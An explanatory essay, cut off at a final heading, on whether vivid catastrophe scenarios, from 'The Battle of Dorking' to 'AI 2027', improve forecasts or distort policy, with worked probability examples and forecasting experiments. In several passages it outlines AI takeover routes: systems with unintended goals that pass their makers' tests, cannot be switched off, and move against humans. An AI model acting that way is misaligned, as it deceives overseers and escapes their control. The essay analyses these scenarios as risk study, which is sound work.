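# Do vivid scenarios of AI catastrophe improve forecasts or distort policy?

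## Catastrophe scenarios and what they are asked to do

A catastrophe scenario is a story about how a disaster could happen. It has dates, places and people making decisions, and it moves step by step from a world its first readers would recognise. Campaigners write such stories to warn the public, while governments, armies and companies write them to plan. The stories can be judged on whether they helped anyone foresee what happened and on whether they made policy better or worse. These judgements can differ, because a story can get the future badly wrong and still lead a government to do something sensible, or get it right and change nothing.

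Most of the evidence comes from British stories of invasion before 1914, Cold War stories of a third world war, and the AI scenarios of the past few years.

### Invasion, world war, AI

Between 1871 and 1914 army officers, journalists and novelists, mostly in Britain, published many stories about a coming foreign attack on their own country, a genre historians call invasion fiction. The model was "The Battle of Dorking" by George Chesney, an officer of the Bengal Engineers. It appeared anonymously in *Blackwood's Magazine* in May 1871, just after the German victory over France and during a British argument about army reform. Chesney had written to the publisher that February, proposing a tale of successful invasion as a useful way to bring home the need to reorganise the army (Clarke 1997, *Before and After The Battle of Dorking*). The pamphlet edition had sold more than 80,000 copies by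 mid-July, about twenty rival stories appeared in response, and the prime minister, William Gladstone, spoke out against its alarmism.

The best-known Cold War example is *The Third World War* (1978), by Sir John Hackett, a retired British general who had commanded NATO's Northern Army Group. The historian Adam Seipp describes the book's origins in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. A British publisher asked Hackett for a fictional account of a general war after several books predicting military doom for NATO had done well. He gathered a committee that included a retired admiral, a former diplomat and a writer for *The Economist*, and they sketched a war set in 1985. The book sold three million copies, many of them to NATO troops stationed in central Europe, and Ronald Reagan said it had influenced his thinking.

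AI scenarios come from a smaller world of researchers and bloggers, who write for AI companies, policymakers and the public. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes how an American company might automate its own research and build machines that nobody can control. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the team's text to make it readable. The team drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, structured games in which players act as governments or companies. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, say that millions of people have since read the scenario, including the US vice president, JD Vance.

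### Scenario, forecast and route

A scenario describes one way the future could go as a concrete sequence of events. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who helped found the method in the 1960s, added that the sequence should focus attention on causes and on the points where somebody has to decide. The definition does not include probability. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) summarises the planners' usual rule that a scenario is plausible if it can happen, however unlikely.

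A forecast is a claim about the future with a probability or a date attached so that somebody can check it, such as "There is a 50 percent chance of X by the end of 2028." *AI 2027* is both a scenario and a forecast, which has caused some confusion. The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely date for AI of general human ability. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch-day post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reported that Kokotajlo's own median for the sudden acceleration in the story had already slipped to 2028. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that roughly four futures in five would be slower. So even at launch, it was a mistake to read the story's calendar as the team's expectation. In November 2025 the authors added a note to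 the front page to prevent this misunderstanding.

The route is the causal path by which a disaster comes about. An enemy could defeat Britain by landing troops on the south coast or by sinking the ships that fed the country, but a larger home army helps only against the landing. Routes also differ in how much warning they give. In the 1970s the Belgian general Robert Close imagined a surprise Soviet attack in peacetime, with no crisis beforehand. According to Defence-in-Depth's *General Sir John Hackett’s The Third World War* (2016), Hackett thought a period of mobilisation was almost certain and included one in his story. A government that expected the attack Close described would need troops permanently in place, while one that expected Hackett's version could rely more on reserves. It therefore matters whether a story gets the route right, even when the danger is real.

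Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. AI stories usually get from present-day software to either of these through AI research automation. AI systems build better AI systems, which do the same work faster, until years of progress take months. In *AI 2027* this loop starts in 2027 and yields superintelligence by early 2028. If the resulting systems have goals their makers did not intend, they can move against humans once enough of the economy runs without human labour, perhaps in 2030. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

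### Four jobs

People use scenarios for at least four purposes: to predict, to widen the range of futures people consider, to rehearse decisions, and to persuade.

Kokotajlo and colleagues chose prediction. Their front page gives "predictive accuracy" as the goal and disclaims any recommendation.

Planners in companies and governments mostly use scenarios to widen the range of futures they consider. The standard example is Shell, whose planning group wrote a set of scenarios in the early 1970s, from producer states restricting the supply of oil to no crisis at all. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's managers had already worked through a disruption. For AI, the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) similarly describes five futures, from a "Slow Burn" in which progress slows to a "Take-Off" in which AI systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks, without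 estimating how likely any of them is. Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published five core AI scenarios with two endings each. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* describes such work as a switch from probabilistic to "possibilistic" thinking, with the focus on impacts. The switch avoids some errors of judgement but remains open to many biases. Scenario planning is meant to cure tunnel vision, but the evidence that it does is mixed, according to Abdelwahed and colleagues.

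The purpose of a tabletop exercise is rehearsal. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people. The game opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff. They practice making decisions under pressure, even if the real 2027 turns out differently.

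Chesney's letter to the publisher makes clear that he wrote to persuade. Kokotajlo's team openly set out to persuade too, with a second story in July 2026. The story is a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026), and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

A scenario's success at one of these jobs is poor evidence that it will succeed at another, and the jobs sometimes conflict. Hackett's committee first sketched a war in which the Warsaw Pact quickly overwhelmed NATO's defences and seized Bonn, and the allies needed an amphibious invasion to return two years later. Serving and recently retired NATO officers who read the draft objected that it was hopelessly pessimistic and would damage civilian morale, so Hackett scrapped much of it and wrote a NATO victory. He explained in a letter that a cautionary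 tale should make children behave better, and that one which merely makes them wet the bed has failed. That was a good reason to change a cautionary tale but no reason to change a forecast, so anyone who later read the book as a general's honest estimate of how the war would go misread it.

The planners' scenarios are poor predictions by design. Shell's scenarios contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. The British government's five scenarios leave out any policy intervention by the British government. That makes them useful for testing policies but not as forecasts, since the government will presumably intervene by 2030. *AI 2040* gives its own plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

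A good forecast does not automatically influence decisions either. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, observe that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts. Part of the reason is that an official who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. A scenario that includes decisions can at least include that information.

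### The case for and the case against

The fullest defence is the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which argues that many proposals sound good only until somebody tries to write down a plausible future in which they work. "Beat China to advanced AI" is a popular strategy, but it includes no plan for what happens after winning, when the loser is a year behind and still racing. The team found a flaw in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause, but realised while drafting the scenario that neither country could verify the other's compliance, because much of the technology needed did not exist. The team therefore added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and changed its real policy priorities too.

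Defenders also value concrete scenarios because, unlike vague warnings, they can turn out to be wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wanted to take a clear position so that people could judge years later who was right, and they offered $100 for each error found and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The remaining argument is that scenarios can help officials prepare. American planners derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that AI scenarios stay underused because nobody turns them into statements of what a government must be able to do. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), borrows the economist Milton Friedman's idea that political change happens in crises and that the people who have a plausible plan ready get their way.

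The best-known criticism of scenarios on the AI side is *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus read a little of *AI 2027* in draft and shares the concern behind it, that the world is unprepared. But he argues that the story relies on thriller technique where it should use evidence. The plot needs many things to go a particular way, and vivid storytelling hides how fast the odds shrink. If eight independent steps each had a 5 percent chance, the full chain would have a chance of about 4 in 100 billion, though this figure applies only to that exact chain and doesn't limit the chance of an AI takeover by another route. Marcus also objects that *AI 2027* contains no serious analysis of alternative futures, so readers come away with only one route in mind.

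Such stories can also serve political or commercial interests. Chesney wanted army reform before he had a plot, and Clarke notes that the plot works only because the Royal Navy is in distant waters when the Germans land. With the fleet gone, conscription looks like the answer. William Le Queux's invasion serial began in the *Daily Mail* in 1906, and according to Cambridge University Library's *Spy Fever* exhibition, both author and newspaper profited from the anxiety it generated. Marcus similarly argues that stories of imminent superintelligence help AI companies raise money and encourage hawks in Washington and Beijing, which speeds up the race their writers want to slow. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) object to the whole subject, arguing in *AI going rogue?* that speculation about existential risk gets in the way of regulating the harms AI does now.

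The two sides agree on much of the psychology. The AI Futures Project lists false confidence, excessive attachment to one scenario, and the simulation heuristic (the tendency to rate easily imagined events as more likely) among the drawbacks of scenarios. It also concedes that a story cannot show which of its parts the author is sure of. Much of the remaining dispute may come from one side looking at writers and the other at readers, in which case both could easily be right. The writers discovered the gap in the verification plan by writing, while the inflated probabilities that worry Marcus are mostly held by readers, who did none of that work.

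### What would count as an answer

A scenario improves forecasts if the people who use it become better calibrated, meaning that the things they call 20 percent likely happen about a fifth of the time, or if it helps them recognise a route to catastrophe earlier than they otherwise would have. The second test matters because a scenario can draw attention to a neglected danger long before anyone can sensibly estimate its probability.

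A scenario distorts policy when it moves money, attention or political effort away from a larger danger, or from one that the same effort could have done more to reduce. A frightening story that leads a government to spend money doesn't necessarily distort policy, because the spending may be right. Judging distortion requires comparing how the effort was used with how else it could have been used. Hindsight settles much of that comparison for the war of 1914, but for AI it is still in dispute. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) distinguishes a camp that fears extinction, a camp that wants to accelerate AI, and a camp concerned with present injustice. Each would rank the dangers differently, so each would see distortion in a different place.

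Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the problem. Probability theory can be used to work out how much an added detail must lower the chance of a story, but not whether readers notice. Researchers can test that directly by giving scenarios to some forecasters and not others and scoring their answers, but only on questions that resolve during the experiment, which questions about catastrophes seldom do. Experiments on audiences measure what people believe or support after reading or watching a scenario, but a change of opinion on a questionnaire does not show that a budget will change.

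Grading old scenarios against events can mislead, even though it looks like the most straightforward test. Famous scenarios are a biased sample, and a sympathetic grader can be too generous to a loosely worded prediction. Sarma and colleagues also list the lack of resolved forecasts about advanced AI among the field's main weaknesses. Warnings are especially hard to grade because people act on them. A warning can succeed by prompting people to prevent what it predicts, which makes the forecast self-defeating. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, helping to bring about what they describe. If Marcus is right about the AI race, some of the correct predictions in *AI 2027* will deserve less credit than they seem to.

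Evidence of an effect on policy has to come from documents such as minutes, memoranda, budgets and diaries. They can show that a minister read a book and what the minister did next. It is much harder to show that the book was the reason, because the same events usually influenced both the minister and the author. Sales figures do not settle the question either. Melby (2019), in *Empire and Nation in British Future-War and Invasion-Scare Fiction, 1871–1914*, argues that many readers took the invasion stories as entertaining spectacle, and quotes another historian of the genre, A. Michael Matin, who admits that their effects on attitudes and policy "must remain largely in the realm of speculation". When Britain set up its Secret Service Bureau in 1909, officials believed in a large German spy network that novelists had helped to popularise, but politicians and journalists had been making the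 same claim.

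## How added detail changes the probability of a story

Gary Marcus objects to *AI 2027* that a plot with many steps becomes unlikely very quickly. This can happen even when each step is likely, because the probabilities multiply. For example, an invented story might have five steps: a company automates its own research, the resulting system has goals nobody intended, the company's tests fail to reveal them, the company sells the system everywhere, and by the time anyone notices the problem nobody can switch it off. If each step has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. At 70 percent a step, the chance is about 17 percent.

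The rule for three steps is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Adding a step to a story can't raise its probability, because each step multiplies that probability by at most 1. A sixth step at 80 percent lowers it from 33 to 26 percent. People often judge the longer story more likely, an error called the conjunction fallacy, perhaps because the sixth step explains how the fifth could have happened.

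### Steps that depend on each other

The word "given" in the rule is easy to overlook, and doing so can do serious harm. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* illustrates this with the case of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose two baby sons died suddenly, about a year apart. At Clark's murder trial, an expert witness put the chance of one such natural death in a similar family at about 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But the boys had the same parents and the same home, so whatever made the first death possible could easily have made the second more likely. Clark spent more than three years in prison before the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction.

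The steps of a catastrophe story share causes too. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of the five steps has a 95 percent chance in the fast world and a 65 percent chance in the slow one. Each step then has an 80 percent chance overall. The full chain has a 77 percent chance in the fast world and a 12 percent chance in the slow one, which averages to 44 percent, compared with 33 percent if the steps were independent. Dependence can also lower the figure, for example if an early accident frightens a government into blocking the later steps. If a forecaster knows only that each of five steps has an overall chance of 80 percent, the chance of all five could be anything from 0 to 80 percent.

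Even people who know the rule can get estimates from it that are too low. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which works out to less than 2 percent overall. By the following spring Trump had survived four. With two stages left at 50 percent each, his chance of winning would have been 25 percent, but his price in prediction markets implied about 75 percent. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), suggests that Silver failed to imagine what he would believe about Trump after watching him win the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start.

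Forecasters can also underestimate the probability of a story with many steps by being too cautious about each one. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* breaks the market's 75 percent into roughly an 80 percent chance of getting enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance of getting through the convention. Such figures sound overconfident, especially to readers who have learned about overconfidence, so forecasters lower them. These reductions compound over many steps. If ten steps each deserve 95 percent, the whole story has about a 60 percent chance, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 85 percent gets about 20 percent.

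The product rule still holds, but a tiny number at the end of a long multiplication is only as accurate as the conditional probabilities that went into it, and somebody has to check whether the outcome requires every step. In the invented story, a thief could spread the system even if the company didn't sell it everywhere. The chance of losing control of the system is therefore higher than 33 percent, which is the chance of that particular story.

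### One story among many

Suppose there are ten independent routes to a catastrophe and each has a 3 percent chance of occurring. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74 percent, so the chance that at least one occurs is about 26 percent. A critic could correctly say of a story about any one of these routes that it almost certainly won't happen, yet the chance of catastrophe would still be about one in four.

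Any sufficiently detailed account of the future is very improbable, including the one that turns out to be true. AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, invents a company called OpenBrain and places its rivals three to nine months behind. If the real gap is a year, the story is wrong on that point, but its main sequence of events could still be right. The useful probability is that of the main sequence without the incidental details.

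Adding up the probabilities of many routes can also mislead, in the opposite direction. If the ten routes are independent and each deserves 1 percent, but a forecaster gives each 3 percent because 1 percent sounds too confident, the combined risk comes out at 26 percent instead of just under 10. At 3 percent each, the combined risk would be 3 percent if the routes always occurred together and 30 percent if no two could. Many AI stories share a premise, such as a system with unintended goals, so treating them as independent would be a mistake.

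One practical remedy is to begin with the disaster and work backwards. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) asks readers to imagine that the arrival of AI with general human ability has gone very badly within about a decade, then goes through different ways it might have happened. Such a list will always be incomplete. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) discusses an old suggestion from risk analysis, which is to add an "other" category that reserves some probability for scenarios nobody has thought of. The paper adds that this category won't stop people from being surprised by what turns out to be in it. But it does keep the probabilities of the known stories from adding up to the whole risk.

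### Why the date in a story reads as a prediction

A scenario writer also has to choose dates. Suppose a forecaster gives some event a 5 percent chance of happening in 2026, 15 percent in 2027, 12 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 9 percent in 2030, with the remaining 49 percent spread thinly over later years and "never". The mode, the most likely single year, is 2027. The running total reaches 42 percent in 2029 and 51 percent in 2030, so the median is 2030.

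If the writer must pick one year, 2027 is a defensible choice, since every other year is less likely. But there is an 85 percent chance that the event doesn't happen in 2027, and an 80 percent chance that it still hasn't happened by the end of that year. Readers don't see those numbers in the story, so they can't tell whether the writer is sure of the date or thinks 2027 is only slightly more likely than the years around it, as Kokotajlo's team found.

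The mode depends on how the forecaster groups the years. If the same forecaster uses two-year periods, 2026–27 gets 20 percent and 2028–29 gets 22 percent, so the most likely period no longer includes 2027, even though the forecaster's beliefs have not changed.

A story with several stages can be unusually fast even when each stage takes its most likely length. For example, a story might have three independent stages, each with a 40 percent chance of taking one year, a 30 percent chance of taking two and a 30 percent chance of taking three. Giving every stage its most likely length produces a three-year story, but the chance of finishing that fast is about 6 percent, and the median is six years.

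In Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener describe a "surprise-free" projection, one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility. They ruled out invasion, revolution, depression and several other shocks from their own projection, but pointed out that such dramatic events had dominated the first two thirds of the century. A forecaster could agree that their projection was the best single guess for the year 2000 and still expect it to be wrong.

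### Spending on the route in the story

A story that is improbable or gets its dates wrong might still affect policy, for good or ill. Suppose a government has 100 units of money and faces two routes to disaster, each with a 10 percent risk. Spending 50 units on a route cuts its risk to 4 percent, and spending all 100 cuts it to 3 percent. Somebody then publishes a gripping story about the first route.

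| Spending | First route | Second route | Summed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 100 on the route in the story | 3% | 10% | 13% |
| 50 on each | 4% | 4% | 8% |

(If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is slightly lower than the sum: 19, 12.7 and 7.8 percent. The ranking doesn't change.)

Whether the story helps or harms depends on what the government was doing before. If the government would otherwise have done nothing, the story cuts the risk by seven points, to 13 percent. That is a large reduction, but the risk is still five points higher than it would have been with an even split, so a vivid story can improve on inaction and still distort policy. If the government was already splitting its money evenly when the story came out, moving everything to the first route raises the risk from 8 to 13 percent.

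The example depends on diminishing returns, because the first 50 units reduce the risk by six percentage points and the next 50 by only one. Concentrating the money would be right if half-measures were useless, as with half a sea wall, or if the second route were unlikely enough. If 50 units always remove 60 percent of the second route's risk, splitting the money is better when that risk starts above about 1.7 percent and worse when it starts below. Even an accurate story about the first route doesn't help a minister estimate the probability of the second.

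### Kahn's case for detail

Kahn defended such stories against people who thought them worthless, but he didn't argue that they were likely. He began writing scenarios at RAND in the 1950s to show the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. Millett (2009) recounts in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* that Kahn insisted the scenarios were hypothetical and saw no use for probabilities in them.

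Kahn's 1960 book on thermonuclear war caused an outcry, and some critics said that nobody should write about the subject in such detail. His reply, *In Defense of Thinking* (1962), argued that nuclear war might be unlikely but was not impossible, and that learning about the risks might help people avoid it. One objector compared the problem to that of a parent who can save only one of two children from a burning house, and argued that agonising beforehand is pointless because the parent will decide on the spur of the moment. Kahn thought the comparison failed because what a country can do in a crisis depends heavily on how it has prepared. But he also warned that assuming the worst was inevitable led to defeatism, poor preparation, and pressure either to strike first or to give in.

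The passages collected in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) show that Kahn considered many routes to war, including accident, miscalculation, deliberate attack and the actions of a third country. His "escalation ladder" had 44 rungs, and he stressed that many paths led from a small crisis to all-out war and that none was inevitable. He admitted that nobody knew the probability of things going wrong or could construct a story that would completely persuade a hostile audience. The lack of such a story weakens his case less than it seems to, because if there are ten routes, each with a 3 percent chance, a sceptic can reasonably reject every story and still be quite wrong about the total. Kahn liked to recall that in December 1938 Lloyd's of London was offering odds of 32 to 1 against war in 1939, which implies a chance of about 3 percent.

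Detail can also help by revealing steps that several routes share, which a planner is unlikely to discover from the statement "AI could be catastrophic". Suppose seven of the ten 3 percent routes require someone to steal an AI system, and better security halves the chance of that. The summed risk falls from 30 percent to 19.5 percent, and the government doesn't need to know which of the seven routes would have occurred.

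Telling a story in order also helps people know what to watch for. Hughes (2011), in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, argues that a chain of events gives its users signposts, so they can tell which path they are on. In the five-step example, the probability of the whole story starts at 33 percent, rises to 51 percent once two steps have happened, and reaches 64 percent after three.

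Despite this arithmetic, Kahn's argument holds up fairly well as a reason to write scenarios. It doesn't work as a way of choosing between dangers, because that requires the probabilities he declined to give. Critics noticed this gap. Prospect, a British magazine, describes the complaint that he was using imagination to study the unknowable, and Shuttleworth, in *Closed System*, a hostile essay in *New Left Review*, says he substantiated few of his conclusions.

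Some later planners tried to avoid the difficulty by telling clients to treat all their scenarios as equally likely. But this is also a probability judgement, and often a bad one, since it treats a 0.1 percent danger as deserving the same budget as a 10 percent danger. Millett, who worked on more than 100 scenario projects, says that in practice teams and executives drift towards the scenarios they find most interesting. He thinks assigning explicit probabilities can make them look at likely futures they would rather ignore, provided they have the time and training to do it. Replacing "probable" with "plausible" doesn't seem to help much either, since Derbyshire and colleagues found that people read the two words in much the same way.

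### Consistency checks

Another defence of detail is that it exposes contradictions. A writer can put a secret project and a worldwide panic about it in the same vague story, but must explain how the secret got out once the events have dates. Planners have a formal version of this check, the cross-impact matrix, which two of Kahn's colleagues at RAND devised. In the version that Millett helped run at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a team chose up to 24 factors, gave each two to four possible outcomes, and assigned a starting probability to every outcome. Experts then judged how much each outcome would raise or lower the chance of every other, and a program adjusted the probabilities and grouped the outcomes that went together.

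Even with only two outcomes each, 24 factors make almost 17 million combinations, so analysts need some way to sort them. The method also accounts for how one step changes the chance of the next, which careless multiplication leaves out. But it takes these relationships from experts' judgement, and experts who share a mistaken view of the world will still produce a consistent matrix. A consistency check can rule out a story but can't show that one is likely, because a very large number of consistent stories remain and at most one of them will happen.

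### Conditional forecasts and warnings that change the outcome

The most modest defence of a detailed scenario is that it is a conditional forecast, a claim about what will happen if certain other things happen. Suppose a forecaster says that a company racing a close rival to automate AI research has a 50 percent chance of losing control of its systems. This could be right even if such a race has only a 10 percent chance of happening. The risk by that route is then 5 percent, and a reader who ignores the condition and takes the risk to be 50 percent will overestimate it tenfold.

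Readers can forget the conditions attached to a forecast. In discussions printed in Daedalus, the oceanographer Roger Revelle recalled an official 1935 projection that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990. It already had about 190 million in 1965. The man in charge of the projection had said the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but according to Revelle, everybody accepted the number and ignored the condition.

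The most useful conditions for policy are the ones a government controls. The political scientist Fred Iklé argued in the same volume that a prediction meant to guide action should compare the consequences of the different things people might do, rather than try to describe the world of 2000. If supervision would cut the racing company's risk from 50 to 20 percent, it would lower the overall risk by three percentage points, because the chance of a race is 10 percent. A minister can compare that reduction with what the money spent on supervision would achieve elsewhere.

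Comparing actions also helps with a problem in forecasting human affairs, which is that people can react to a forecast in ways that change the outcome. Iklé's example of a self-fulfilling forecast was a Federal Reserve chairman who causes the market to fall by predicting that it will. His example of a self-defeating forecast was a prediction of a population explosion that leads people to prevent it.

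Sometimes a forecaster can correct for the effect of publishing a forecast. Iklé cites a method from the economist Herbert Simon for election forecasts. Suppose a candidate would get 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but every point above 50 in a published forecast shifts a fifth of a point of the vote to the underdog. If the forecaster publishes 60 percent, the candidate will get 58, but a published forecast of 58.3 percent will match the result.

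A catastrophe warning may have no single probability that stays correct once it is published. For example, a government might act only if the forecast risk is above 15 percent, and its action might cut the true risk from 20 percent to 5. Publishing any figure above 15 percent would then lower the risk to 5, and publishing any other figure would leave it at 20. The forecaster can still be accurate by giving both risks and saying what each depends on, which is hard to do in a story with one ending.

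The outcome in the budget example is worse if the warning is self-fulfilling. Wohlstetter quotes Kahn on the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which two countries with vulnerable forces may each be tempted to strike because each expects the other to. Suppose the country spends the 100 units for the first route on weapons that frighten a rival, making the second route more likely. If the second route's risk rises from 10 percent to more than 17 percent, the summed risk exceeds 20 percent, and the country is less safe than if nobody had read the story.

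A sound warning can also produce a policy that backfires. In Daedalus, Iklé gave the example of Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Analysts had spent years persuading Washington to do something about the spread of nuclear weapons, and in his view the resulting programme helped the weapons spread. Another participant, Harold Orlans, doubted that any policy could have delayed the spread by more than a year or two. Kahn sided with Iklé and said that experts had predicted the effect, but the programme's advocates had never bothered to check.

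## Experiments on forecasters who use scenarios

Adding a detail to a story can make people, including professional forecasters, think it is more probable, even though the detail can't raise its probability. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension.

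The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the break alone and more than three times as high, 0.47 percent, for the invasion and the break together. These averages are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.

A duller example had a smaller effect. The forecasters put the chance of a 30 percent drop in American oil consumption at 0.22 percent, and the chance of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 percent. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a large drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning them adds less. Their general explanation was that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge the chance of both. Relations probably would break if Soviet troops invaded Poland, and people's sense that this is likely raises their estimate of the chance that both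 happen.

### Was it really a mistake?

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* rules out the explanation that the first group misread "a break" as "a break without an invasion", because each group saw only one statement and the first group's statement didn't mention an invasion.

A better excuse is that the forecasters who were asked only about the break never thought of Poland, while those who read about the invasion learned of a route they might have missed and reasonably gave a higher number. In that case the first group's estimate was too low, and the story would have improved it. The Istanbul results can't settle this, because each forecaster gave only one of the two estimates. Neither event happened in 1983, but the probabilities were so low that this is almost no evidence about which group was closer.

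However, people still make the mistake when they see both statements. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher answer to the second question, which can't be right because every man in the second group is also in the first.

Two small changes to the question greatly reduced errors. The error rate fell to 31 percent when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25 percent when they gave numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11 percent with both changes. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when questions use frequencies. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by Collins, reviews the dispute centred on this claim. Gigerenzer was mostly right about the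 heart-attack question. A forecaster could use the same method on a scenario by picturing 1,000 versions of 1983 and estimating how many contain a break in relations, then how many of those begin with an invasion of Poland. Because the second group is part of the first, it is hard to give it a larger number.

Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because of the conjunction fallacy. Another reason was that scenarios are well suited to outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds. Scenarios are much worse at showing how a careful plan could fail, because there may be many ways to fail, each of them unlikely.

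### Imagining an event and listing its parts

Imagining an event can make people think it more likely, even without a long or well-argued story. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked some students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking students to explain the victory as well made no further difference, so Carroll concluded that the outcome seemed more likely just because it had become easier to imagine.

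Carter won, so the students who had imagined his victory made better forecasts, but only because the experimenter happened to put them in that group. The effect was also inconsistent. In a second experiment, students who imagined a good season for a champion college football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. When other researchers had people write about one team winning a coming game, the exercise influenced people who supported neither team but didn't stop fans from expecting the result they wanted.

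In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler offered a broader theory, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death from an accident" covers the same deaths as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. Listing an event's components in this way is called unpacking. Unpacking an event raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

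In the Istanbul experiment, adding the invasion of Poland made the event narrower, so its probability should have gone down. Unpacking an event into a list of accidents leaves the event unchanged, and a higher estimate may be an improvement if the person had forgotten about drowning. But unpacking also gives a writer an easy way to change readers' estimates without any evidence. Describing ten kinds of AI takeover and summing up every other future as "things go fine" will probably make takeover seem likelier, while listing ten ways for things to go fine will probably make it seem less likely.

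People with relevant experience are susceptible too. Researchers gave a fictional missing-person case to 32 men who had planned searches. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than those who first broke down the possibility that the person was still inside. Most of the planners also gave the separate possibilities probabilities whose total was too high. Listing far-fetched possibilities can have the opposite effect. In another experiment, students gave "death from a natural cause" a higher probability than a version that listed unlikely natural causes.

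### Experts on Canada and Japan

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years collecting predictions from political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divided the experts into foxes, who are open-minded and self-critical, and hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything. In a review with the same title, LeCompte writes that the foxes consistently forecast better and the hedgehogs predicted too much change.

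Scenario exercises were an exception to the foxes' success. Consultants sell these exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, and Tetlock tried them on his experts. He had the experts imagine many ways Canada might break up and many ways the Japanese economy might develop. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the results in *Mind Wide Open*, a post first published on Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent, as they should when exactly one outcome must happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for the Canadian outcomes added up to 158 percent.

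Tetlock's explanation fits support theory well. The expert starts with a vague idea, the break-up of Canada, and then adds details, such as Quebec seceding, the Maritime provinces staying with Ontario, and Alberta considering joining the United States. Each version seems plausible while the expert is thinking about it, and the others become hard to keep in mind, so the expert raises the probability of each outcome without lowering the rest enough.

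The experts' forecasts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen. The foxes who specialised in the country concerned were the most affected, presumably because they knew enough to make every scenario convincing and were open-minded enough to take each one seriously. Hedgehogs dismissed the odd possibilities and did better. This is a concern for AI scenarios, since open-minded specialists are the people most likely to work through them.

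The experts' loss of accuracy is weaker evidence against the scenario exercise than their probabilities adding up to 158 percent, which is an error whatever happens to Canada. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made its break-up seem more likely was bound to make the experts' forecasts less accurate. A similar exercise on the Soviet Union in 1988 might have improved their forecasts.

### Training that improved forecasts

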